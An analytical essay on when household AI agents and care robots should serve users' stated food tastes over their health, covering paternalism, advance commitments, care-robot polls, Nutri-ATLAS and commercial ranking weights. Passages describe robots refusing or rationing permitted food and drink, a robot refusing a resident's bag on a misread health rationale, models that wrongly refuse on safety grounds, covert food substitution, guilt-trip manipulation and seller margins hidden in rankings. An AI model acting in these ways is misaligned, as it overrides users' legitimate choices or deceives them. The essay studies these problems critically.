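# When household AI should serve stated tastes and when it should serve the user's health

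## Tastes, goals and health in a request for food

A household AI agent is a program, sometimes connected to a robot, that plans meals, orders groceries or fetches food from the kitchen. The more it learns about what people like to eat, the better it does the job. But many people like food that is bad for them, and many of these people wish they ate differently. This raises the question, long debated in medicine and politics, of when, if ever, one party may steer another toward what is good for them. Steering here means any deliberate attempt, open or hidden, to move a person's choice in one direction.

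Suppose a 52-year-old woman with high blood pressure tells her home agent in January that she wants to eat less salt. At ten one evening in March, she asks it for salted crisps. The agent can fetch a bag from the cupboard.

### Four things the agent could serve

When a user asks a household AI for food, the agent could serve her stated taste, which is what she says she likes or asks for now. It could follow her revealed preference, the economists' term for the pattern of her past choices, such as ordering crisps most weeks since Christmas. It could serve her reflective goal, which is what she says she wants for herself when she thinks about it calmly. Or it could serve her health, regardless of what she has said about it.

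The request and the order history favour the bag of crisps. Her goal and her health seem to count against it, but she said "less salt", which doesn't rule out crisps. If she has cooked without salt all week, the bag may fit her plan, and an agent that doesn't know what else she has eaten can't tell whether there is a conflict.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) drew up a similar list for AI in general and found fault with every option. An AI that follows instructions literally can give people what they asked for but didn't want, as happened to King Midas. This is a minor concern here, since the user knows what crisps are. It is more relevant that a clear intention can still rest on bad information or bad reasoning. Revealed preferences are hard to identify because many different sets of wants can explain the same behaviour. Someone might buy crisps every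 week because she loves salt, because she loves crunch, because the cupboard is otherwise empty, or because her husband eats half the bag. People also choose things that harm them, out of ignorance or addiction or because they give the future too little weight. Serving a person's objective interests avoids some of these problems, but Gabriel ends up preferring principles that combine the person's own direction with objective limits. Under such principles, the request for crisps and the user's health both count, but the agent still has to decide how much weight to give each.

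*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences are evidence of what a person values, and that an AI system shouldn't treat them as the target. On this view, the January remark and the March request are both evidence of what the user values. That seems right, but it leaves the agent with two pieces of evidence that conflict.

### January against March

Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2020) studied this kind of disagreement in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice* by running a free home grocery delivery service for 389 shoppers in low-income parts of Chicago and Los Angeles, who didn't know they were in an experiment. Each shopper chose a basket from a list of 20 foods a week ahead. On the day, the delivery person brought the basket and some extra foods, and offered up to four exchanges. The extra foods had all been on the original list, so shoppers who made an exchange were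 choosing differently from the same options. About 46% exchanged at least one item, and the new baskets had fewer fruits and vegetables and more calories, mostly from fat.

Before later deliveries, the shoppers could give up the right to exchange, and 53% did. But only 44% of those who had made exchanges earlier signed up, compared with 60% of those who hadn't. The people with the most to gain from binding themselves were the least likely to do it, which is a problem for any agent that plans to wait until users ask to be held to their earlier choices.

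Sadoff and colleagues call the practice of treating the advance choice as the real one "simply tradition". Judged by the values behind the advance orders, the typical exchanger lost about 5% of utility, the economist's measure of how much a person values what they get. Judged by the values behind the choices at the door, being free to exchange gained them about as much. Because these results conflict, the economists also estimated values from only the foods that people treated the same way both times. By that measure, half of the exchangers had made themselves worse off, so a rule of always following the advance order would have helped about half of them.

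The same model gives some support for using an agent that knows the individual. Forcing everyone to keep their advance order would leave between 15% and 30% of people worse off, depending on which set of values is used to judge. Forcing only those whose steady choices showed a clear loss would leave between 0.2% and 7% worse off. These are model estimates, and nobody has tested the targeted rule on real shoppers.

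People's food choices on the day aren't always less healthy than the ones they make in advance. In *Present Bias in Choices over Food and Money* (Danzer and Zeidler, 2024), 73 students at a Bavarian college canteen chose lunches for the same day and for a week later. When choosing for the same day, they tended toward less healthy main dishes but healthier desserts, so whole meals were about equally healthy either way. The study was small and the students knew they were taking part in research, but it should make an agent slow to judge an evening's eating by one bag of crisps.

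There is also a philosophical case for siding with her January wish to eat less salt. Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, distinguished desires for things from desires about desires. Wanting crisps is a first-order desire, and wishing she didn't want them is a second-order desire. If she wants her desire for less salt to be the one she acts on at ten in the evening, that is a second-order volition. His famous example is an addict who takes a drug while wanting not to act on the craving. Course notes from Pomona College quote the passage in which this addict can say that what moves him is "a force other than his own". Frankfurt contrasted him with the "wanton", who also has conflicting desires but no preference about which one he acts on.

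If the woman is like the unwilling addict, an agent that holds back the crisps is helping her resist a craving she doesn't want to act on. But her January remark doesn't show that she is like the addict. She may just want both crisps and lower blood pressure, and weigh them differently on different evenings.

The agent can ask her what she wants, but asking can change her answer. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, describe preferences as layered, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to broad values. All of these layers change over time, and interaction partly creates them. People give different answers to differently worded questions, so an agent that asks "are you sure?" every night may create the doubt it then records. Not asking has effects too, because giving her crisps on demand for a year can form a habit.

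### What would be good for her

All of that concerns what she wants, which is a separate question from what would be good for her. Philosophers usually sort answers to the second question into three families, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes.

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain. They count both tonight's enjoyment and any suffering from a stroke fifteen years from now. One bag adds very little to the risk of a stroke, so a hedonist would probably fetch it, but might not if the user ate a bag every night.

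Desire theorists hold that a life goes well when the person gets what they want. The crudest version counts only present desires, so the agent should fetch the food the user asks for. But that version also implies that a furious teenager should carry out a threat he'd regret for life, which is why most desire theorists consider the whole of a life, and some give priority to desires about its overall shape. This supports January's goal, provided it really is a desire of that kind. Other desire theorists ask what the user would want if she knew all the facts. On a strict desire theory, however, fulfilling a desire benefits her only if she actually has it. If she would want less salt only after reading about blood pressure, then low-salt food tonight satisfies no desire of hers, and anyone who thinks it benefits her is relying on a different theory.

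That different theory is usually an objective list theory, which holds that some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Friendship and knowledge are the standard examples, and health is an obvious candidate. But pleasure and autonomy, or running one's own life, can also go on the list. Health is at most one part of well-being on any of these views, so telling a machine to serve her health is different from telling it to serve her well-being.

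The theories disagree most sharply when the agent deceives her. Suppose it fills her bowl with reduced-salt crisps that she can't distinguish from regular ones, and doesn't tell her. A hedonist would say that she has lost nothing and that her health may benefit. A desire theorist would object that she wanted salted crisps and only thinks she got them. Robert Nozick's "experience machine", an imaginary device that gives people a wonderful but false life, divides philosophers in the same way.

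In practice, too, people can enjoy one option more but feel better off after another. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, built one system to recommend news articles that people actually wanted to read and another to recommend articles they would ideally want to read. They compared the two among 2,504 participants for whom the recommendations differed. People chose to read the "actual" pick more often (52% against 40%) and enjoyed it more, by half a point on a seven-point scale. Yet those who read the "ideal" pick felt better off afterwards, by 0.7 of a point, and said they were somewhat more likely to use the service again. The study tested news articles rather than food, and it measured whether people felt better off, not whether they were. Still, the result suggests that serving a reflective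 goal can reduce enjoyment somewhat without losing users' goodwill.

No theory of well-being determines what the agent may do, because someone can believe that the crisps are bad for her and also that nobody has the right to stop her.

### Nudges, manipulation and paternalism

A nudge is a change in how options are presented that shifts choices without forbidding any option or changing its price much. The idea comes from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein. If the agent lists snacks for her with unsalted nuts at the top and crisps at the bottom, it is nudging her.

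Manipulation is influence that works through deception, pressure or the exploitation of a weakness instead of through the person's own reasons. If the agent tells the user that her husband will be so disappointed when he finds the empty packet, it is guilt-tripping her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) includes guilt trips among everyday manipulative tactics. Philosophers disagree about what these tactics have in common. Some say they bypass reason, while others consider them a form of trickery or pressure.

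The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines an act as paternalistic if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, is done without their consent, and is done only because of a belief that it will benefit them. An agent that keeps the snack cupboard locked to a user without her consent, solely for her own good, meets all three conditions.

Soft paternalists allow interference only when a choice may not be informed or voluntary. In John Stuart Mill's example, a bystander may stop a man who is about to step onto a damaged bridge, but only for long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. Similarly, a household AI might pause before serving a user crisps because they are a new brand with twice the salt of her usual one. If she knows this and still wants them, a soft paternalist would serve them, while a hard paternalist may still refuse.

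Interfering with a person's means is different from interfering with her ends. If she wants less salt and wrongly believes these crisps are low in salt, stopping her corrects her choice of means. But if she has decided that taste matters more to her than her blood pressure, stopping her overrides her ends.

Because of the consent condition, the exact wording of what the user said in January matters. "I want to eat less salt" states a goal, while "Don't give me crisps in the evening, even if I ask" is a standing instruction about how the agent should treat later requests. An agent that treats every goal as a standing instruction assumes permission the user hasn't given.

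### What the agent could do

At ten in the evening the agent has at least these options:

- Comply: fetch the bag.
- Inform: tell her how much salt is in it, and fetch it if she still wants it.
- Ask: find out whether she still wants to keep to what she said in January.
- Offer an alternative: suggest unsalted nuts, with the crisps still available.
- Rearrange the options: list the crisps last, or store them on the top shelf.
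- Change the food: serve a reduced-salt version.
- Persuade: make the case for skipping them tonight.
- Refuse: leave the bag where it is.

The order of this list doesn't show how harmful each response is. Refusal is blunt, but she can see it, argue with it and get the crisps from the cupboard herself. If she can't walk to the cupboard, a robot's refusal is much more serious. If the robot quietly changes the food, she gets a bowl of crisps and doesn't know there is anything to object to. "Persuade" can mean anything from giving one good reason to nagging for a month. Even accurate information can influence her choice, since a figure for salt draws her attention to health and away from taste.

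### Changing the story

The right response may also depend on where the goal came from. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks when an AI system may resist someone's stated preferences for their longer-term flourishing, and who is entitled to define flourishing. Four variations on the example illustrate these questions.

Suppose she never gave a goal, and the agent's only information about her blood pressure comes from reordering her tablets. Does a diagnosis justify anything beyond telling her how much salt is in the bag?

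Suppose instead that her husband set the goal when he installed the agent. He may be afraid for her health, or he may just want less mess in the house. If two people share an agent, whose goal should it follow when only one of them is eating?

Perhaps it was her doctor, who knows far more than she does about salt and blood pressure but has no special knowledge of how much an evening's pleasure matters to her. Did she adopt the advice as her own, or just nod and go home? And does a doctor's advice authorise the AI in her kitchen to act on it?

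Finally, suppose she has since dropped the goal. If she told the agent in February that she was sick of bland food, she has changed her mind. Most people never announce such a change. Two months of crisps could mean that she has given up the goal, or that she is failing at it and still cares about it very much. An agent that guesses wrong will either pester her about a goal she has dropped or fail to help her with one she still has. How can the agent tell which is true, and how many times can it ask before it is nagging her?

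## Care robots asked to bring alcohol and junk food

In February 2015 the Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank on robot design and policy, polled the public about two people who can't fetch their own food. Emma is a 68-year-old alcoholic who is too frail to cook or carry things, so a care robot does both for her. Her doctor has advised her to quit drinking, but she tells the robot to bring her a drink. Jack is 42 and severely obese. A recent stroke left him unable to use his right side, so he needs help with every meal. His doctor has advised a healthy diet to lower the risk of another stroke, but he tells the robot to bring him junk food.

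Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reports 325 responses to the question of whether the robot should obey the patient never, sometimes, often or always. Respondents answered once supposing that the patient owned the robot and once supposing that someone else did, such as a hospital or a worried relative. More than three quarters said the robot should obey at least some of the time if the patient owned it, but fewer than half said so if someone else did. The number of people who answered "sometimes" or "often" hardly changed. Most of the difference came from people switching from "always" to "never", as almost half of those who answered "always" for a patient who owned the robot did.

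Yet when the poll asked directly whether ownership should matter, respondents split evenly. Some may have been inconsistent, but the same result would appear if the half who thought ownership mattered changed their answers and the other half kept theirs.

Robohub's *Should ownership influence the decision-making of a care robot?* (2015) invited anyone to take the poll, so the percentages are weak evidence of what the general public thinks. The shift between the two answers is better evidence, because the same people gave both. But the invitation said the poll was about ownership, which may have led people to give ownership more weight than they otherwise would.

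### What ownership can settle

A hospital that lends a patient a wheelchair can ask for it back and forbid her to take it on the beach, but it can't forbid her to take it to the pub. Owning a care robot seems similar. The owner may decide who repairs it and how long the loan lasts, but owning the robot doesn't entitle them to decide what Emma drinks in her own house.

Respondents may have been using ownership as a stand-in for who sets the robot's rules, which seems to matter to users. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 young adults how much in control they would feel with four versions of a home robot. Involving a third party in programming or operating the robot lowered ratings by about two points on a five-point scale, while letting the robot act on its own lowered them by about 0.9. Participants expected to feel largely in control of a robot they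 had taught themselves, even though it acted on its own. The sample was tiny and the participants were only imagining the robot, but the result suggests that Emma might resent a rule from her son more than one she had made herself.

Nothing in either story suggests that the patient agrees with the doctor. Emma's doctor has advised her to quit, but she may not intend to. A respondent who wanted the robot to refuse was therefore siding with the doctor's advice rather than with a reflective goal of Emma's.

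### Surveys of robots that overrule patients

More recent studies have mostly been about patients who refuse medicine. Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues (2023), in *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, ran four experiments with 2,150 people in total. Participants read about a human or robot nurse whom a doctor orders to medicate a patient by force. They approved more of nurses who respected the patient's wishes than of nurses who obeyed the doctor. They also judged force by a robot more harshly than force by a human, even when told the robot was competent.

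*Ethics 4.0* (Soares, Piçarra and colleagues, 2023) used a version of the story without force. A home nurse called Lena, who is either human or a robot, explains why the medicine matters. She then either respects the patient's refusal or says that the patient will have to take it. The 524 participants, mostly Brazilian and Portuguese, found Lena's conduct more acceptable when she respected the refusal (5.2 against 4.5 on a seven-point scale), and whether she was human or a robot made no significant difference. But they rated her as slightly more competent and trustworthy when she overruled the patient. A manufacturer that relied on trust ratings alone could therefore build a robot that overrules people more than its customers think is right.

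These results don't apply neatly to Emma, because declining to pour someone a drink doesn't invade her body as forcing a pill on her does. But a robot that rations alcohol has to track how much someone drinks, and people mind that too. In *Perceived Algorithmic Care Intensity and Older Adults' Autonomy in Community Smart Care*, Huang (2026) ran an experiment with 233 participants and a survey of 298. More intensive automated care was associated with a weaker sense of autonomy, partly because people felt that the system was deciding for them and that they were being watched. Among people who were good with technology, intensive care was less strongly linked to the feeling that the system was deciding, but its link to feeling watched was no weaker.

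### Is the request voluntary?

John Stuart Mill held in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may restrain an adult only to prevent harm to others. He would let someone who knows the danger cross a damaged bridge, unless that person is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think.

Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, developed these exceptions into a fuller test in *Legal Paternalism* (1971) and *Harm to Self* (1986). A choice is fully voluntary if the person is competent, knows the relevant facts, is free of coercion and manipulation, and isn't in a state that distorts judgment, such as rage, drunkenness or exhaustion. Few choices meet all these conditions, so Feinberg asked whether a choice was voluntary enough, and he required more voluntariness when the harm was more likely, more serious or harder to undo. In one of his examples, a patient asks a doctor for a harmful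 drug. The doctor has good grounds to refuse if the patient wrongly thinks the drug is safe, but the case for overruling him is much weaker if he knows the risk and says the pleasure is worth it.

Jack seems to know the risk, since he has had one stroke and his doctor has warned him about another. The robot could ask him one question to check that he understood the warning. It would have to give him time to answer, because a stroke that weakens the right side of the body usually damages the left half of the brain, which handles language in most people. The robot could mistake Jack's trouble finding words for confusion.

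Emma's addiction makes her case harder. If she is like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, her request isn't fully her own. But many heavy drinkers have no wish to stop. Cravings also vary in strength, and a woman who can put off a drink until her grandchildren have left has some control over it. On Feinberg's sliding scale, her first drink of the evening may be voluntary enough, but her fifth may not. By the fifth she is also drunk, which would distort her judgment even if she weren't an addict, so the robot has a reason to pause that it didn't have at the first drink.

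Emma's weak legs don't affect her judgment, so relying on a robot for every errand doesn't make her requests less voluntary. But it can make her agreement to rules less voluntary, because someone who is afraid of losing the robot may accept rules she dislikes.

Cognitive decline can change whether a robot should bring what someone asks for, but a diagnosis alone doesn't. England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that adults can decide for themselves, requires capacity to be assessed separately for each decision, and doesn't allow an unwise choice to count as proof of incapacity. A woman with early dementia may be able to choose a pudding even if she can't manage a mortgage. But if she can't remember that she has already had four drinks, even just after the robot tells her, she can't weigh up whether to have a fifth. Someone else may then have to decide. A caregiver quoted in *Human-Centered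 Reflections on Care Robots* (2026), commenting on robots that help patients in bed, would ask the patient for consent, or a family member if the patient had dementia. Whoever decides should still consider what the person enjoys.

### When the robot is the only way to get a drink

Emma can't pour her own drink, so if the robot refuses, she goes without until a visitor comes. Refusing her therefore needs a strong justification.

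Refusing Emma alcohol may also be dangerous. When a heavy drinker stops suddenly, withdrawal can cause seizures, delirium and death. A robot that took the doctor's advice literally and abruptly refused her every drink could put her through an unsupervised detox. Jack runs no such risk from missing a burger, but he has to eat, so a robot that refuses him one must bring him something else.

A robot can also refuse because it has misunderstood the request. In *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023*, Paster, Rogers and colleagues (2023) imagine Mohammed, a care home resident with breathing problems and depression who misses smoking. He asks a robot to help him relax and to fetch his bag from another room. The robot offers chewing gum. When he insists on the bag, it concludes that he wants a cigarette and refuses in order to protect his health, suggesting meditation or a talk with a nurse. Paster and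 colleagues admit that the bag might contain only a phone, and that their method assumes Mohammed shares the goal of staying healthy when he might prefer to smoke. A robot that brought the bag would avoid both mistakes, and staff could still enforce the smoking ban.

In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot that refuses to serve an alcoholic a beer. They would require any robot that refuses an order to explain why. They would let the person who gave the order override the refusal by accepting liability for the result, but only if the order endangers no one else. This suits Jack well, but it wouldn't work for someone with advanced dementia, who can't meaningfully accept liability.

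### Limiting autonomy now to protect it later

One defence of refusal appeals to autonomy itself. Jenkins and Draper (2015), in *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship*, drew on 21 focus groups with 123 older people, relatives and professional carers in Britain, France and the Netherlands. They concluded that carers may limit older people's autonomy in the short term to protect it in the longer term. The same argument could apply to Jack, although he is younger, because another stroke could leave him unable to speak or use his other arm, and so remove most of his remaining choices.

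This argument is persuasive when the danger is serious and immediate. If Emma has just taken a strong sedative, alcohol could stop her breathing, and refusing her one drink might keep her alive to make later choices.

The argument is much weaker on an ordinary evening. One burger barely changes Jack's risk of a stroke, while a refusal certainly takes away his choice that night. The robot would have to refuse for months to make much difference, and that is no longer a short-term limit. Almost any unhealthy habit threatens someone's future autonomy a little, so the same reasoning would let a robot enforce bedtimes. Emma, at 68 and in poor health, may not live to use the autonomy that the robot is trying to preserve. The argument also assumes that a carer may limit her autonomy now so that she has more later, but if autonomy is a right, that choice is hers.

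The focus groups offer only qualified support. They were part of a European robot-companion project whose ethical framework ranked autonomy above safety and four other values. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (Zhong and Schmiedel, 2025) reports that participants agreed with that ranking except where safety was at risk. Jenkins and Draper also warn that people who lose control over a robot may reject it, which would leave Jack without the burger or the robot's help.

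Emma's drinking also affects other people, and Jenkins and Draper think writers on care robots have neglected those people. If a robot helps someone get a drink that worsens her health, her carers may have more work later. Their focus groups discussed Louis, 75, who plays online poker through his robot and whose family wants to reprogram it to stop him. Some professional carers suspected the family of protecting an inheritance. Some older participants were more sympathetic to the family, because Louis's children would have to deal with any debts. Jenkins and Draper conclude that a leisure interest like Louis's should sometimes give way to other people's interests.

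A daughter who has to lift Emma after every fall has a similar claim, but it is about her own back and sleep, and she should say so instead of calling it concern for Emma's health. It gives her a right to decide how much care she will provide, though less clearly a right to ration her mother's gin.

### Objecting twice and then obeying

Many respondents to the 2015 poll looked for a compromise. One proposed a mode in which the robot would refuse once or twice, perhaps with some "caring rhetoric", and then obey.

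Jack may learn something from the robot's first objection, and Emma may use the moment to reconsider. The second objection adds nothing new. Emma will also soon learn that the robot always gives in on the third request, and from then on the refusals only make her repeat herself. Two refusals a night add up to 730 a year. If Jack has trouble speaking, repeating each request for a burger is harder for him than for someone who talks easily.

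The robot would also be bluffing, since it says no when it intends to say yes. It could instead mention the doctor's advice, ask whether she still wants the drink, and bring it if she does. After a few evenings it should stop reminding her, unless something has changed, such as a new prescription.

### Rules that patient and doctor set together

Another respondent suggested that the patient and the doctor "go through the programming together". Emma could then tell the robot, with her doctor present, to bring no more than two glasses of wine an evening, whatever she says later. If the robot refused her a third glass, it would be following her own instruction, which removes most of the objection to refusing her.

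Philosophers call this a Ulysses arrangement. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens, and orders them to ignore him if he begs for release. Some people with bipolar disorder make similar arrangements with their psychiatrists, authorising treatment that they expect to refuse when manic. Emma's arrangement is harder to defend. Ulysses knew that his ship would soon be out of earshot, but Emma will want wine again tomorrow and the day after. She may also be lucid when she asks for a third glass at nine o'clock, unlike a manic patient who may have lost the capacity to decide.

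So Emma must be able to revoke the instruction. Mill thought that nobody could validly sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give it up for good. An instruction that Emma could never cancel would have the same fault on a small scale. But if she can cancel it at the moment she asks for a drink, it is only a reminder. A reasonable middle course is to let her cancel at any time, with effect from the next morning. She then goes without the extra glass for one evening at most, even if she has really changed her mind. If she cancels on Tuesday and still wants a third glass on Wednesday, the robot should bring it.

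Some events should suspend the instruction at once. If Emma starts to shake and sweat, the robot should call for medical help instead of reminding her of her rule. She could also include exceptions for birthdays. Jenkins and Draper want everyone to agree on the terms of a robot's use in advance, and they suggest that older people revisit their decisions about health data at intervals. Emma's instruction could likewise lapse after a month unless she renews it, so that she isn't bound by a resolution she has forgotten.

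Philosophers disagree about which of Emma's wishes should count if she later develops dementia. Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that a person's earlier, competent wishes should govern her care. Critics, including the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser, replied that carers owe more to the person as she is now. The critics seem right about a glass of wine. If Emma is upset every evening because of a rule she can't remember, the rule harms her now, and she may have few years left to benefit from it.

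How she came to agree also matters. If a hospital lends robots only to patients who accept its drinking rules, her signature shows that she wants the robot, but not necessarily that she wants the rules. Many patients will never sign anything, and in Sadoff and colleagues' grocery experiment, shoppers who had strayed from their earlier orders were less likely than the others to commit themselves in advance.

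Finally, a robot running on current models may not follow the instruction. *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested ten vision-language models, the kind of AI that plans a household robot's actions from camera images. Across more than 8,000 generated scenes in which human values conflicted, the models tended to favour safety and people's routines. When prompted to prioritise a value they did not usually favour, they chose the wrong action about 80% of the time. A robot with such a model might refuse to bring Emma's first glass on safety grounds, although her instruction allows two.

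### Other people in the house

Emma and Jack give orders only about their own food. A 2021 competition at RO-MAN, a human-robot interaction conference, gave teams a harder task. They had to program a simulated robot to fetch things for a single mother, her teenage daughter, the daughter's college-aged boyfriend, a baby and a dog. Robohub's *RO-MAN Roboethics Competition* (2021) describes JEDI, the only full entry. Its robot acts for the mother and does only what she would accept doing herself. It delivers no alcohol while she is out, and it won't bring the boyfriend a drink unless she asks for it. It refuses the daughter's request to bring the baby chocolate if the dog is in the room, because chocolate is poisonous to dogs.

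With the dog in the garden, the robot would have to guess whether the mother would give the baby chocolate. It makes sense for the robot to defer to her on this because she is responsible for what the baby eats. She can also refuse her boyfriend a beer because it is her beer and her house, but if he is an adult, she has no authority over his diet.

The same distinction settles many disputes between adults who live together. A husband can tell the robot to leave his own chocolate alone, but he can't tell it to keep his wife's chocolate from her, however worried he is about her weight, unless she has asked for that. If she can no longer decide for herself, someone has to speak for her, and families may not agree on who. In Jenkins and Draper's focus groups, some participants wanted Louis's sons, not his daughters-in-law, to deal with his gambling, even though the women were doing much of the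 caring. Emma could avoid that argument by naming someone while she can still make the choice.

Mill exempted children from his harm principle, and parents normally decide what small children eat. When Yang and colleagues asked about a robot preparing a snack for a child with allergies, participants put more weight on keeping control themselves. A robot should follow a parent's rule against peanuts no matter who asks for them, including the babysitter and the child. Rules about sweets can loosen with age, and a sixteen-year-old who buys crisps with her own money has a fair claim to eat them.

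Parents' authority over what a child eats also has limits. If a father tells the robot not to feed his overweight ten-year-old daughter before dinner, and she says at four that she is hungry, the robot should bring her something plain and tell him it did. If her parents disagree about dessert, it can follow whichever of them is looking after her that evening, as a babysitter would.

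## Fridges and shopping assistants that learn what people eat

Emma and Jack ask their robots for one thing at a time. A system that plans meals or fills a shopping basket has more influence, because it decides which foods to suggest, and in what order, before anyone asks for a specific food. Whoever builds it has to specify in the code how to weigh a person's tastes against their health.

### How Nutri-ATLAS chooses a meal

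*Nutri-ATLAS* (Kallakuri, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Johns Hopkins University in which a language model suggests meals and directs a four-legged robot with a camera. A user might say she had oatmeal and an apple for breakfast and would like an idea for lunch. The system matches both foods to entries in a US government database and looks up their nutrients. The language model then works out which nutrients she is short of and sets a target for the next meal. If the system has no record of the food in the house, the robot walks to the kitchen, inspects the fridge and records what it sees. The system searches nearly 10,000 foods and 82,000 recipes for foods that would fill the gap, similar foods that could replace them, and recipes that use them, preferably with ingredients she already has. Finally, the language model writes the suggestion.

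The system draws her tastes from a preference memory, which holds her restrictions (such as allergies or limits due to illness), her likes and dislikes, what she has eaten, and which earlier suggestions she accepted. It removes options that break a restriction, so a user with a peanut allergy never sees a recipe with peanuts. It uses tastes only to rank the remaining options. Each food's score is the share of offers she accepted, so a food she took eight times out of ten scores 0.8. A food the system has never offered gets a neutral 0.5.

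When no recipe meets every condition, the system drops the nutrient targets first, then the requirement that the recipe use the recommended foods, and finally the user's dislikes. It always keeps the dietary restrictions. So when the kitchen is nearly bare, a user with no medical restriction gets food she likes ahead of food that fills her nutritional gaps. This order is reasonable, since people tend not to eat what they dislike, but it puts a judgement about taste and health in a fallback rule that few users would ever see.

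This system would have no good way to store the remark of the woman who said in January that she wanted to eat less salt. If it stored the remark as a restriction, it would rule out salted crisps every evening, as though she had given a standing instruction. If it stored the remark as a preference, two months of accepted crisps would count against it. Most people often fall short of their goals about food, but the preference memory has no separate place for such goals.

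The acceptance score is also a rough measure of taste. If someone turns down soup the first time it is offered, on a hot day, soup gets a score of 0. If the system then ranks soup so low that it is rarely offered again, the score has little chance to recover. The score also counts a salad as accepted even if the user leaves half of it.

### What the tests covered

Kallakuri and colleagues tested parts of the system on standard datasets. When asked for substitutes for a food, it put a correct one in its top ten about 90% of the time. On 2,269 recipe requests with conditions, it scored 77.5 on a measure that combines accuracy and completeness, compared with 63.7 for an earlier system.

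It was much worse at estimating what people had already eaten. To save power, the researchers ran a small version of the language model on the robot. In tests on written descriptions of meals, that version got the energy content roughly right 35.5% of the time and was off by an average of 213 kilocalories, or about two bananas. Even the best version was roughly right only 51.2% of the time. The search for nutritional gaps uses these estimates, so some of the gaps it finds won't exist.

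The researchers also reported meals for five patient profiles from a public dataset. All five meals met the target for carbohydrate, and none contained anything the patient was allergic to. But none of the patients had high blood pressure. The recipe collection also has no figures for sodium or sugar, so the researchers made no claims about either, and the system couldn't have identified low-salt recipes for the woman in the example.

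The system handled nine requests on a real robot in a home-like space. It respected every allergy and illness the requests mentioned, but passed only 28 of 42 checks on whether its suggestions matched the food that was there.

Nobody tracked what people ate, so it is unknown whether they would keep accepting the suggestions for a month, or eat any better if they did. The robot also can't explain a suggestion or ask a user what she meant, so it can't simply check whether she still wants "less salt." Kallakuri and colleagues would like a later version to take its targets directly from a dietitian and flag departures from them for review. A user who has agreed to meal suggestions hasn't necessarily agreed to have information about her diet sent to a clinic.

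### A fridge that writes reports

Fridges on sale to the public monitor food more simply. In December 2025, Samsung (2025) announced a new Family Hub refrigerator whose camera system uses Google's Gemini model to recognise food. The earlier version could identify 37 kinds of fresh food and up to 50 packaged products that the owner had registered, but nothing in the freezer or the door. Samsung planned for the new one to recognise packaged food without registration.

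The 2026 fridge also has a feature called FoodNote, which gives the household a weekly report on its food. This seems gentler than a refrigerator robot that recommends snacks, because people draw their own conclusions from the report. However, the report covers the whole household, not each person. A camera can record that the cheese left the fridge, but not who ate it or whether it was thrown away. If the new model has the same blind spots as the old one, a family that eats mostly frozen pizza could get a report that lists mostly vegetables. A husband could also use the report to check up on his wife, which she may not have expected when they bought the fridge.

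### Putting a number on health

A simple scoring rule makes the designer's choice easier to see. Suppose an agent ranks dinners by

score = (1 − w) × taste + w × health

where taste and health both run from 0 to 1, and w is the weight on health. Pizza has a taste of 0.9 and a health value of 0.3. Lentil curry has 0.7 and 0.8. When w is 0, pizza wins by 0.9 to 0.7. As w rises from 0 to 1, pizza's score falls by 0.6 and the curry's rises by 0.1, so the curry catches up when w = 0.2 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.29.

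Someone has to choose w. A designer who leaves health out has still chosen a value, 0, which favours whatever the user already eats. Small differences in w can matter a lot. Unless the agent also has a rule for variety, the user sees pizza at the top every night when w is 0.25 and curry every night when it is 0.3.

The health values usually come from a nutrient score, a single grade or number for how healthy a food is, and the choice of score can change the result. With a more lenient score that gave pizza 0.5 instead of 0.3, the curry would win only if w were above 0.4.

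A weighted sum also lets a high enough taste score outweigh almost any harm to health, whereas a filter doesn't. Nutri-ATLAS in effect gives allergies infinite weight. That is right for peanuts, which can kill an allergic person in one meal, but it would be far too strict for salt, because a single salty dinner makes very little difference.

The person who eats the dinners is the obvious one to choose w, but hardly anyone could say whether they want 0.25 or 0.3. The agent could instead ask whether she would like to replace two of this week's pizzas with something healthier. She might want w at 0 on Fridays and 0.4 on other days. If the agent never asks, everyone gets the manufacturer's setting.

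### The seller's share of the score

Many shopping agents belong to a shop or earn money from one. This adds a third term to the score, v × margin, where v is a weight and margin is what the seller earns on each dish, scaled from 0 to 1. Say the margin is 0.8 for pizza and 0.1 for lentil curry. At w = 0.4, the curry leads by 0.74 to 0.66 without the third term. With it, pizza ranks first again once v exceeds 0.08 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.11.

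| Weight on health (w) | Weight on margin (v) | Pizza | Lentil curry | Top of the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.70 | Pizza |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.72 | Pizza |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.74 | Curry |
| 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.76 | Pizza |

With these figures, each increase in v cancels an equal increase in w, so a seller could cancel the effect of the user's health setting without changing the setting itself. The user would see pizza at the top of the list and couldn't tell whether it was there because she likes it or because the shop earns more from it.

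An advertising fee works like a margin, and the fees are large. Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, took $331 million in advertising and other revenue in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Instacart ad revenue gains 23% to $331m in quarter before DoorDash deal*). That was $3.62 per order and 30% of its revenue.

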